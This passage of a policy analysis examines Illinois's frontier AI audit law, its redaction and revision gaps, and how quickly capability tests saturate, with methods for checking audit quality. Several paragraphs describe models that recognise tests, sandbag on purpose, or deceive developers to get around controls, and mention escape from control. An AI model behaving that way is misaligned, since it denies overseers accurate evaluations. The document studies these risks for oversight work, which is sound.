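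The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brings it under the DSA's audit rules. The first audited period begins four months after OpenAI receives notice, and the auditor must finish within a year of that period's start. The first audit should be complete by about the end of 2027, shortly before the Illinois audit duty begins. It will cover OpenAI's DSA duties, including its assessment of systemic risks, but the law does not specifically require a test of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

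## The Illinois frontier AI audit law and the tests it would rely on

Illinois, like the EU, requires a yearly audit without prescribing a method. Section 10(d) of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes this duty on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

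### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

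The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, how it decides on a release, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore checks whether the framework addresses the ten topics, whether the company followed it, and whether the company published the other documents that section 10 requires, such as a report on each new model. The enrolled Act does not contain the ban on "unreasonable" risk that NetChoice attacked, so neither the auditor nor anyone else has to decide under the Act how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

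The audit covers all of section 10, including section 10(f), which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking such statements brings the auditor closer to assessing the danger itself. If a company states that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, an auditor without a good test cannot tell whether this is true. But the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor may only need to ask what grounds the company had.

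The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reforms. Brundage and colleagues argue that a ban on result-based fees does not remove the incentive to please a client, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The Act has no limit on how long an auditor may serve the same company, no waiting period for staff who move between developers and audit firms, and no back-checks.

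Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It is unclear whether these materials include the model. A company could argue that someone checking compliance with a written policy needs the records of past tests, not permission to run new ones. The company may also require auditors to work on its premises and limit what they copy or write down. These precautions protect trade secrets, but they would make it harder for anyone else to repeat the audit.

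The auditor's report must:

- describe whether the company "substantially complied" with section 10
- explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate
- assess the company's internal controls in detail
- disclose the audit's methodology, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The duty to disclose the methodology improves on the EU's platform audits, in which firms did not consistently explain how they had tested compliance with each obligation.

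### Redactions

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act.

A recent voluntary assessment shows how much evidence redaction can remove. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can see where evidence is missing but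 cannot judge it for themselves.

The Illinois Act requires companies to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, but the state, like the public, may see only the redacted version. The Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted reports that officials hold, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but no clause requires a company to hand one over. The attorney general might get the full report through a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue. An enforcer who has read only the redacted copy could struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

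### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

| Subject | What the Act provides | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The legislature |
| Companies audited | Revenue above $500 million | The legislature |
| Frequency | Every year | The legislature |
| Object of the audit | Compliance with section 10 | The legislature |
| Audit method | The auditor chooses and discloses it | Auditors |
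| Professional standards | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Professional bodies and auditors |
| Passing grade | "Substantially complied", with no definition | Auditors, the attorney general and courts |
| Danger thresholds and model tests | Whatever the company's framework specifies | The company |

The law's fixed terms could become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. A company with powerful models but few customers might also avoid the audit for years by staying below the revenue limit. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products. Because only another Act can change these terms, the law could lock in outdated rules about who gets audited.

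Auditors have much more freedom over the method and could adopt a better procedure next year without anyone's approval. But the Illinois General Assembly did not assign any body to write audit standards, so nobody has clear authority to require a better procedure.

The nearest thing to a revision mechanism is a yearly report to the governor and legislature. From 1 January 2029, the agency must report on safety incidents and relevant developments, and may recommend "updates to this Act". It can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, so it might be able to afford expert staff. But nothing requires the agency to evaluate the audits or legislators to respond. The first report may also come too soon to be useful, because the framework and audit duties begin only a year earlier and the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Unlike the European Commission, which could replace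 the car test but had no deadline for doing so, the Illinois agency must report every year but cannot change the statute itself.

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois ones. When signing the bill, Pritzker said, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. Under section 17, a company may comply with designated federal rules instead of the Illinois ones, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The section preserves the audit requirement but doesn't fix the audit method, and Congress could still override the state law.

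### New York and the European code

New York's legislators had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. New York thus dropped its audit requirement before it took effect, as happened with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for small companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that advocates had also failed to get an audit requirement into California's law.

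The EU took another approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to having qualified outside evaluators test those models for severe risks, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because this outside check is a test of the model itself, unreliable tests would directly weaken it. An Illinois auditor checks the company's compliance and could still complete the audit.

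### A modest audit and a vague promise

The NYU Stern center considers the complaint about immature methods weak. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the center expects the law to encourage the growth of expertise. It also calls the audit "relatively modest". Experts still disagree about how to measure a model's safety, but an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework does not need to settle the question.

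This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can perform the audit, but a weaker one to the ritual argument. An auditor who does not judge the safeguards can discover that a company isn't following its own policies (policy-practice decoupling), but not that the policies it follows fail to achieve their purpose (means-ends decoupling).

The outcome also depends on how the company writes its framework. The center notes that several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". Consider two hypothetical companies:

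| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Two outside teams will test every new model, and we will not release it if either finds that it helps novices make a pathogen | We may consult outside experts where appropriate |
| What happens | One team tests the model, and the company releases it | Nobody outside the company tests the model, and the company releases it |
| Likely audit finding | A material deviation | No deviation from the promise |

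Company A did more testing but gets the worse report. It also risks a fine, because the Act lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in its framework.

The Act offers some protection against this. A framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its danger thresholds, so an auditor could report that a document without any thresholds violates section 10, even if the company followed every word of it. Customers, insurers and journalists can also compare the published frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must explain why. But the Act requires only a description of the company's approach, and an auditor who wanted to keep the client could accept a very thin description, as EY accepted Facebook's definition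 of "frequently" in its first DSA audit. The Act also lacks the EU's instruction that auditors add comments when they have reservations about a company's benchmark.

Law firms' advice suggests how companies will prepare. Cooley recommends building "audit-ready governance structures", keeping consistent records of model evaluations, and reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. It warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. Better records and rehearsals could improve safety, because staff may discover a missing test before an outsider does. But Power's theory predicts the same preparations, since he argues that organisations rearrange their work to make it auditable.

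The NYU Stern center wants the Illinois agency to publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Guidance would be quick to revise, but auditors could ignore it. A substantive standard would make it harder to pass off empty promises as compliance, but officials would have to decide what counts as good risk management while the methods are still immature, a problem that Illinois's more modest audit avoids.

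### What auditors could use

Auditors will have existing proposals to draw on. The most detailed one for frontier AI is a set of assurance levels by Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | We found no evidence that this model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | A gap between the company's documents and its practice |
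| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million a year | The company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million a year | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

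The researchers thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but were much less sure of these. Level 2 suits the Illinois audit because its auditors interview staff, read decision records and compare policy with practice. Level 1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they could miss the deviations that a compliance audit should find. The Act doesn't specify a level, and a company might try to satisfy it with the cheaper one. Cost would be a poor reason to do so, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

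The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI, has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It deals mainly with the relationship between evaluator and developer. The evaluator's pay must not depend on the findings, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and should be free to choose their methods, and readers should learn what limits the company placed on access and publication. An Illinois auditor could adopt these terms immediately. Doing so would make weak tests easier to recognise but would not produce better tests.

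ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. A company can have an outside body certify that it complies, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for these certifiers. The standards could help an auditor judge whether a company has an orderly system for managing risk. However, they apply to organisations of all kinds and do not specify how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least once every five years, which is slow compared with how quickly frontier AI changes.

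Accounting firms have the most general experience of auditing. In the US, accountants audit financial statements under the profession's "generally accepted auditing standards" and follow separate standards when reporting on whether an organisation complied with a law. Both sets of standards include rules for planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting it. The Illinois audits may, like the DSA audits, be much stricter about concrete duties than about systemic risks.

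None of these sources gives auditors an agreed way to decide whether a company's evidence of safety is good enough. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own criteria, whereas the Illinois Act permits audits that only validate the company's.

The first audits could still be influential. According to MultiState, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements apart from Illinois's audit requirement, and OpenAI supports using them as the basis for a national standard. Developers will probably write one framework for all three states. If another state adds an audit, companies will want that state to accept the report they already buy for Illinois, and accepting it would spread the method used in the Illinois audit.

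### How fast the tests age

A company's framework will rely partly on tests of its models, so the quality of the audit depends on how long those tests stay informative. METR's "time horizon", a common measure of AI capability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year.

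| Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Between yearly audits | 12 | About 10 times |
| From the signing of the Act to the start of the audit duty | 18 | 32 times |
| Lifetime of the first Sarbanes-Oxley audit standard | 36 | About 1,000 times |

The last row extrapolates the trend much further than anyone can forecast, but it does show that a three-year revision, which was quick in accounting, would be slow for a model test.

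The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size in the November trend's doubling time would put yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. But a systematic error in the human task times as large as the differences between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. With an error of that size, the true figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours, so a framework that required extra safeguards at 40 hours would be hard to apply.

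The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

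Some critics doubt that these trends describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

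If Naam is right, the danger from AI may be growing more slowly than a tenfold yearly increase suggests. The tests would still become too easy just as soon, because that depends only on how well models score on them. Auditors would also have another reason to ask whether a benchmark measures anything that matters outside the test.

### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when models complete nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. This happened to METR's tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from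 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Even METR's staff found it hard to judge progress from such a test. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours was close to the January forecast, although the newer tasks make the two numbers hard to compare.

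METR's remedy was to add longer and more open-ended tasks, but those take time to build and try out on people. AI may not yet be much help with this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Other researchers also run out of suitable tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures, but that its analysis was limited mainly by a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models.

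A test that is sensible when an auditor approves it could become saturated, and stop being informative, before the next Illinois audit. Suppose that in January 2028 a company's hardest test tasks take an expert 400 hours and its best model has a time horizon of 200 hours. On METR's trend, the model's horizon would reach 400 hours in less than four months and 2,000 hours by the following January.

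How saturation affects safety depends on the test's purpose. Developers often use tests of dangerous capabilities to rule out a danger. If a model can't do an easy part of building a weapon, it probably can't do the whole job. Once the model can do the easy part, the test no longer supports that conclusion. The company may then add safeguards as a precaution, or decide that the test was too easy and rely on its own judgement. Saturation of this kind is therefore visible and tends to cause concern.

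A test of safeguards can become misleading as it ages. Suppose a company checks that its model refuses 500 known attempts to trick it into giving dangerous instructions. The model may keep refusing all 500 while outsiders discover new tricks that work. It would still get a perfect score, and an auditor who checked only that the company had run the test would have nothing to report.

Models that can recognise a test cause a similar problem. They may behave more cautiously during a safety test than in ordinary use. They may also do badly on purpose when testers look for a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike saturation, these behaviours may not show in the scores.

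Brundage and colleagues want level 2 auditors to look for sandbagging using access to the model's internal workings. They also want companies to promise not to train on the auditors' questions, and auditors to plant distinctive data in their tests that would reveal a broken promise. The Illinois Act requires none of this. It does acknowledge that models may deceive, since companies must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

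### Do checks of governance last longer?

An auditor's questions about how a company is run should stay relevant longer than the tests. For example, it will still make sense in 2030 to ask who can approve a release. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing different subjects at different intervals.

| What changes | Proposed check | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and incident response | Once or twice a year | Yearly audit |
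| Training runs, releases and serious incidents | A review after each event | The company reports releases and incidents itself, and the auditor checks section 10 duties at the next audit |
| Model behaviour, filters and settings | Continuous automatic monitoring | No independent check between audits |

Yearly audits suit governance but are too infrequent for models, because a company might change a filter or give its model access to a new tool the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, but an Illinois report has no expiry date.

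This difference supports the NYU Stern center's case. The legislature focused on the company's conduct, the part of the audit that will last longest. If a state had written a list of model tests into its statute in 2026, it would probably have needed to replace much of the list before the first audit. But an approval procedure can work perfectly for years while the test scores that managers approve lose their meaning, and the audit would then remain useful only as a check on procedure.

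Governance checks may not stay valid either. METR estimates that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. If AI systems take over more of the research and testing, an auditor who interviews employees and reads their approvals will learn less about how the company reaches its decisions.

An auditor can still examine how a company maintains its tests. The company's framework must describe how the company will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. For example, a company could promise to replace a capability test within 60 days of any model completing 80% of it, and an auditor could check that promise without knowing how to design the replacement. But the Act doesn't require such a trigger, and a company that set one would risk a fine if it replaced the test late.

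## What the cases share, and what would test the objection

The six cases differ in what the law fixed in place and in how long a known fault lasted, but in all of them the company being examined pays its examiner, except in the Gujarat experiment.

| Case | What the law fixed | Who could revise it | Revision lag | Who chose and paid the verifier | Independent measure of the outcome | Did verification come apart from the risk? |
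|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European car test | The whole laboratory procedure | The Commission and a committee of national officials | About 12 years | The manufacturer | Yes, fuel records and later on-board meters | Yes |
| Gujarat pollution audits | The visits, the report format and the hiring of auditors | The regulator, with the High Court's permission | About 6 years, for the hiring rules | The plant (software has assigned auditors since 2015) | Yes, during the experiment | Yes, through false readings |
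| Sarbanes-Oxley control audits | The duty to audit, with the method left to a regulator | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | Under 3 years | The company | Partly, through corrected accounts | In some companies |
| New York bias audits | The formula, but not the data | The city's consumer department | More than 3 years so far | The employer | No | In many audits |
| EU platform audits | The form of the report, but not the tests | The Commission | Too early to say | The platform | Partly, through Commission investigations | Apparently, for systemic risks |
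| Illinois AI audits | Who gets audited, how often and against what | The legislature for the duty, auditors for the method | Audits start in 2028 | The developer | No | Not yet known |

### Do freezing and ritual go together?

Lock-in and checkbox compliance occurred together in the car test and in New York. In Gujarat, the rule on hiring auditors was hard to change, but the audit method itself was sound, and many auditors neglected it. The Sarbanes-Oxley and platform audits show signs of checkbox compliance without a locked-in method.

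None of the six cases clearly shows a method that stopped changing and still tracked the risk well. Such methods probably exist, but people have little reason to write about them.

The PCAOB moved fast when companies complained about its first control-audit standard, but far more slowly on the rules for how audit firms check the quality of their own work. According to the Federal Register (2024), the board took these rules over from the accounting profession in 2003 on an "interim, transitional basis". It published a paper on replacing them in 2019 and adopted the replacement about five years later, in May 2024, when the interim rules had lasted 21 years. The rules governed audit firms and had been written by the firms' professional association, so the firms probably had less reason to press for a change.

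Some remedies for lock-in make checkbox compliance harder to detect. Leaving the audit method open, for example, makes it easier to revise but harder to enforce. A second reviewer can recalculate a New York impact ratio from the applicant data and show that the auditor got it wrong, but can't recalculate an auditor's judgement that a platform manages its systemic risks well.

Frequent revision also makes it hard to compare results over time. When Europe changed its car test, the gaps measured under the old and new tests were no longer comparable. If an AI developer replaced its safety tests every year, outsiders would have no continuous series of results in which to notice drift. The developer could avoid this by running both the old and new tests on the same model for one round, though this would require some extra testing.

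Other remedies, such as back-checks and random assignment of auditors, avoid this trade-off because they work with any audit method, including one that changes often. But the table can't show how much it matters who pays the auditor, because that hardly varies across the cases.

### Nobody drew these cases at random

The share of failures in the table almost certainly overstates how often mandates fail, because researchers write few papers about mandates that work without incident. They studied the car test first because the gap was large and later because of a scandal. They studied Gujarat when the regulator already distrusted its own audits, and New York because its law was the first of its kind.

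There is also a bias in the other direction. The evidence of ritual is clearest for the car test and Gujarat, which are also the two cases with the best independent measurements. They may have been the worst cases, or other regimes may be just as bad and nobody has measured them.

Six cases can still refute a general claim. The Sarbanes-Oxley audits refute the claim that a mandate always freezes its first method, and the platform audits count against the claim that an open method prevents ritual. To estimate how often these outcomes occur, someone would have to list every audit mandate that a group of legislatures passed in, say, 1990–2010, draw 50 at random, and ask the same two questions of each. If 40% of the sampled mandates had frozen their first method, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That estimate would be rough, but it would be a much better basis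 than six cases for predicting what happens in Illinois.

### How accountants measure audit quality

Accounting researchers have worked on this for decades without settling on a definition. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, describe the main candidates. One, from 1981, is the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. That is a product of two numbers:

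*quality = chance of discovering a fault × chance of reporting it once discovered*

Suppose one auditor finds 40% of faults and reports 90% of those, while another finds 90% and reports 40%. Both report 36% of all faults, but the first needs a better method and the second needs better incentives. The objection to immature audits is mostly about finding faults, whereas the main problem in Gujarat was probably incentives.

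DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, prefer to define audit quality as greater assurance for the reader that the accounts are good. They note that researchers use many indirect measures of quality, with little guidance on choosing among them. Practitioners tend to ask whether the auditor followed professional standards. An AI audit could follow such standards but score badly on the indirect measures and give readers little assurance.

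Rajgopal and colleagues tested 14 of the indirect measures against 141 SEC enforcement cases and 153 lawsuits against auditors. The best measure was whether the company later restated its accounts, which predicted all six of the most common allegations. The sample is limited because known bad audits are rare and aren't a random selection, most of the lawsuits were settled, and the researchers had no set of audits they could certify as good.

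Daniel Aobdia had better evidence, the PCAOB's confidential records of which audits its inspectors had examined and found deficient. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, a working paper, covers 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, of which 27% were deficient. Restatements again did well as a measure of audit quality, but all the public measures together explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in inspectors' findings. In the published version, *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality*, only three of 15 measures matched both the regulators' judgements and the audit firms' own.

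Researchers had often treated an auditor's warning that a company might fail as a sign of a good audit, because issuing one takes some courage. Aobdia found that audits with such warnings were more likely to be deficient, possibly because the warning protects auditors from lawsuits and so lets them do less work. A severe-looking AI audit report is therefore weak evidence of a thorough audit.

The other detail concerns results that barely pass a threshold. In Aobdia's data, audits of companies that barely avoided a loss were more often deficient, which recalls the Gujarat readings just below the legal limit. Rajgopal and colleagues found the opposite for small profits in the lawsuits and enforcement cases they studied. If a developer's models keep scoring just below its own danger threshold, the pattern alone proves nothing, but somebody should repeat the measurement.

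Some of these methods have already been proposed for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They want a body modelled on the PCAOB to carry out inspections, and public reports at least quarterly on the number and quality of auditors.

### Six tests for frontier AI

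| Test | What to measure | Result that would support the objection | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision lag against useful life | The dates on which a model test comes into use, stops being informative and gives way to a successor | Tests are uninformative more than half the time, and for longer than before the mandate | A successor is usually ready when the old test fails |
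| Random back-checks | The difference between auditors' results and those of a public body | Auditors' results are consistently more favourable | Differences are small and go both ways |
| Prediction | Whether later incidents occur in areas that auditors criticised | No more often than chance would produce | Much more often than chance |
| Audit effort | Hours spent on documents and on direct testing | Nearly all hours go to documents, even where a usable test exists | Auditors test directly where they can |
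| Changes made | Decisions that a developer altered because of the audit | Only records and wording change | Launches, safeguards or tests change |
| Improvement or hardening | The procedures auditors add and drop each year, and the share of planted faults they find | The same procedures continue and the share falls | Auditors drop failed procedures and the share holds or rises |

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to register their questions, metrics and criteria before seeing results. The same precaution makes sense for testing this objection. If a critic and a supporter of the Illinois law agreed in 2027 on which results would support the objection and which would count against it, neither could change those criteria in 2031 after seeing the results.

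**Revision lag.** If a test stays informative for *U* months and its replacement arrives *R* months after that, an informative test is available for *U* / (*U* + *R*) of the time. For a test that stays informative for a year, that is 25% if the replacement takes three years and 80% if it takes three months. A low figure would not by itself show that the law caused the delay, because Illinois lets developers choose their tests, and they might have been just as slow without an audit. To attribute the delay to the law, the figure has to be compared with the same companies' figure before 2028, or with the figure for tests they run outside the audited framework.

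A public body could begin by back-checking a fifth of the audit work, as in Gujarat. Five companies produce only five audits a year, so it should sample individual checks rather than whole audits. If each audit contains 200 checks, a fifth of the checks across the five audits would be 200 back-checks a year. Most should repeat the original check exactly, but some should test the same claim in another way, because an exact repeat can confirm a misleading result, as it would have with the old European car test.

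The body would also need more than the auditor's published account of the method. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examined a common way of checking an AI benchmark, altering the questions slightly to see whether the conclusion survives. It applied this check to two models and five safety benchmarks, and demonstrated five kinds of set-up error that could produce a conclusion without showing in the reported numbers. None of its own results met all six of its conditions for calling a result confirmed. The case study is small, but it suggests that a back-checker needs the auditor's code to look for such errors, and a separately written version to avoid inheriting them.

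Agreement between auditors can mislead as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an AI company's staff understand the research that AI systems do for them. For a pilot, it sets a target of at least 90% agreement between auditors, to test whether the scoring rules are clear. Suppose two auditors ignore the evidence and each passes 95% of items at random. On average, they would both pass 90.25% of items and both fail 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% and meet the target.

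Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. The two random auditors score (0.905 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or zero. If they had agreed on 95% of items, they would score about 0.47. When nearly everybody passes, as may happen in the first Illinois audits, kappa is less misleading than the raw agreement rate.

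*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied American medical device plants and found that inspection results reliably predicted product recalls, but that the predictions became unreliable as the same inspector kept returning. Compared with an inspector's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspector had concluded. The government, not the plants, paid these inspectors, so familiarity seems to be a problem in its own right. The researchers recommend rotating inspectors, which Illinois does not require of its auditors.

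INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) covers 4,767 inspection outcomes, far more data than anyone will have on AI. Five AI companies are too few to compare good performers with bad ones, but comparing topics might work. Each developer's framework has to cover ten topics, so rating every topic yearly would give 150 ratings over three years. Suppose auditors criticise 30 of the 150, and 12 incidents follow. If the criticisms did not predict incidents, about two of the 12 would fall in the criticised areas. Assuming the incidents are unrelated, eight or more would fall there by chance only about once in 1,700 times.

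A company that fixes what the auditor criticised may prevent the incident, so good audits can look as if they predict nothing. Whoever runs this test must therefore separate the criticisms that led to repairs from those the company ignored.

**Effort.** Bjelle and Sydnes's case study in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management* found that companies managed safety largely through workers' experience, little of which was written down, while auditors concentrated on formal documents and evidence from higher levels of management. The hours spent on an audit are easy to record, but a fair measure would count only those spent on claims about what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, because documents are the right evidence for some other questions, such as who approved a release.

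It is hard to show that an audit changed a developer's plans, because the developer can always say it was going to delay the launch anyway. The developer could address this by filing its planned launch date, safeguards and tests with a third party before the auditor reports, then explaining any later departures from them. A finding that an audit changed nothing is more informative if faults were planted beforehand, because then somebody knows there was something to fix.

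### What a clean record from five companies can show

Suppose the law covers five companies and none causes a catastrophe in the first three years of audits, a total of 15 company-years. If each company has the same yearly chance *p* of causing one, and the chances are independent, the probability of no catastrophes in that period is (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

| True yearly chance at each company | Probability of a clean record |
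|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 18% | 5% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record rules out only yearly risks above about 18% per company. At 18%, the five together would have a better than even chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. To rule out a yearly risk of 1% per company, the five would need a clean record of about 60 years.

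The record is even weaker evidence about whether the audits helped. Someone might think it equally likely that the audits do nothing, leaving each company's yearly risk at 2%, or that they halve it to 1%. A clean record over three years has a probability of 74% in the first case and 86% in the second, so it should raise this person's probability that the audits work from 50% to only 54%.

The 15 company-years also aren't fully independent. The companies use similar techniques and may share auditors and tests, so the data contain less information than 15 separate trials would. And the risk will change as the models do. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence about the danger, but it wouldn't show that the audit had been an empty ritual, because even a good audit lowers a risk without removing it.

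### Near misses and planted faults

Near misses are more common than disasters. Brundage and colleagues point to industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which investigate near misses as early warnings. For AI, a near miss might be the theft of a model that the thief never used, or a safeguard failure that hurt nobody.

Illinois will collect few of these. The Act the Illinois General Assembly passed lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report, usually within 72 hours. Three require harm to have already occurred. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, count only if the theft leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The state's yearly report will contain only anonymous, combined figures, so outsiders won't be able to match incidents to a company's audits. The agency could,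 because it will hold both the incident reports and the redacted audits.

A count of near misses is also easy to misread, because it rises when people become more willing to report them. Better measures are the share of near misses that the company found before an outsider did, and the share that occurred in areas where an auditor had given a clean report.

A faster test is to hide known faults in the material under audit, with the developer's agreement, and see which ones the auditor finds. The faults might include a missing approval for one test, an altered date on another, or a version of a model with a safeguard switched off. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, did something similar on a small scale. It used AI models to audit short machine-learning experiments, then planted defects in copies of the experiments and ran the audits again on each copy. It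 did this only once, near the start. Tests of an AI developer's auditors would need new faults every year, because the auditors would learn to look for the old ones.

The idea has a theoretical basis in work by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention. Rahman argued for contracts in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In Gujarat, pollution varied enough on its own for back-checks to test whether auditors reported the changes. A developer's approval records may look identical from month to month, which makes planting changes more useful there.

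Small numbers are less of a problem with planted faults. If auditors find 18 out of 20, the true detection rate is probably between 68% and 99%. If they find five, it is probably between 9% and 49%. Planting four faults at each of five companies would therefore be enough to tell a high detection rate from a low one.

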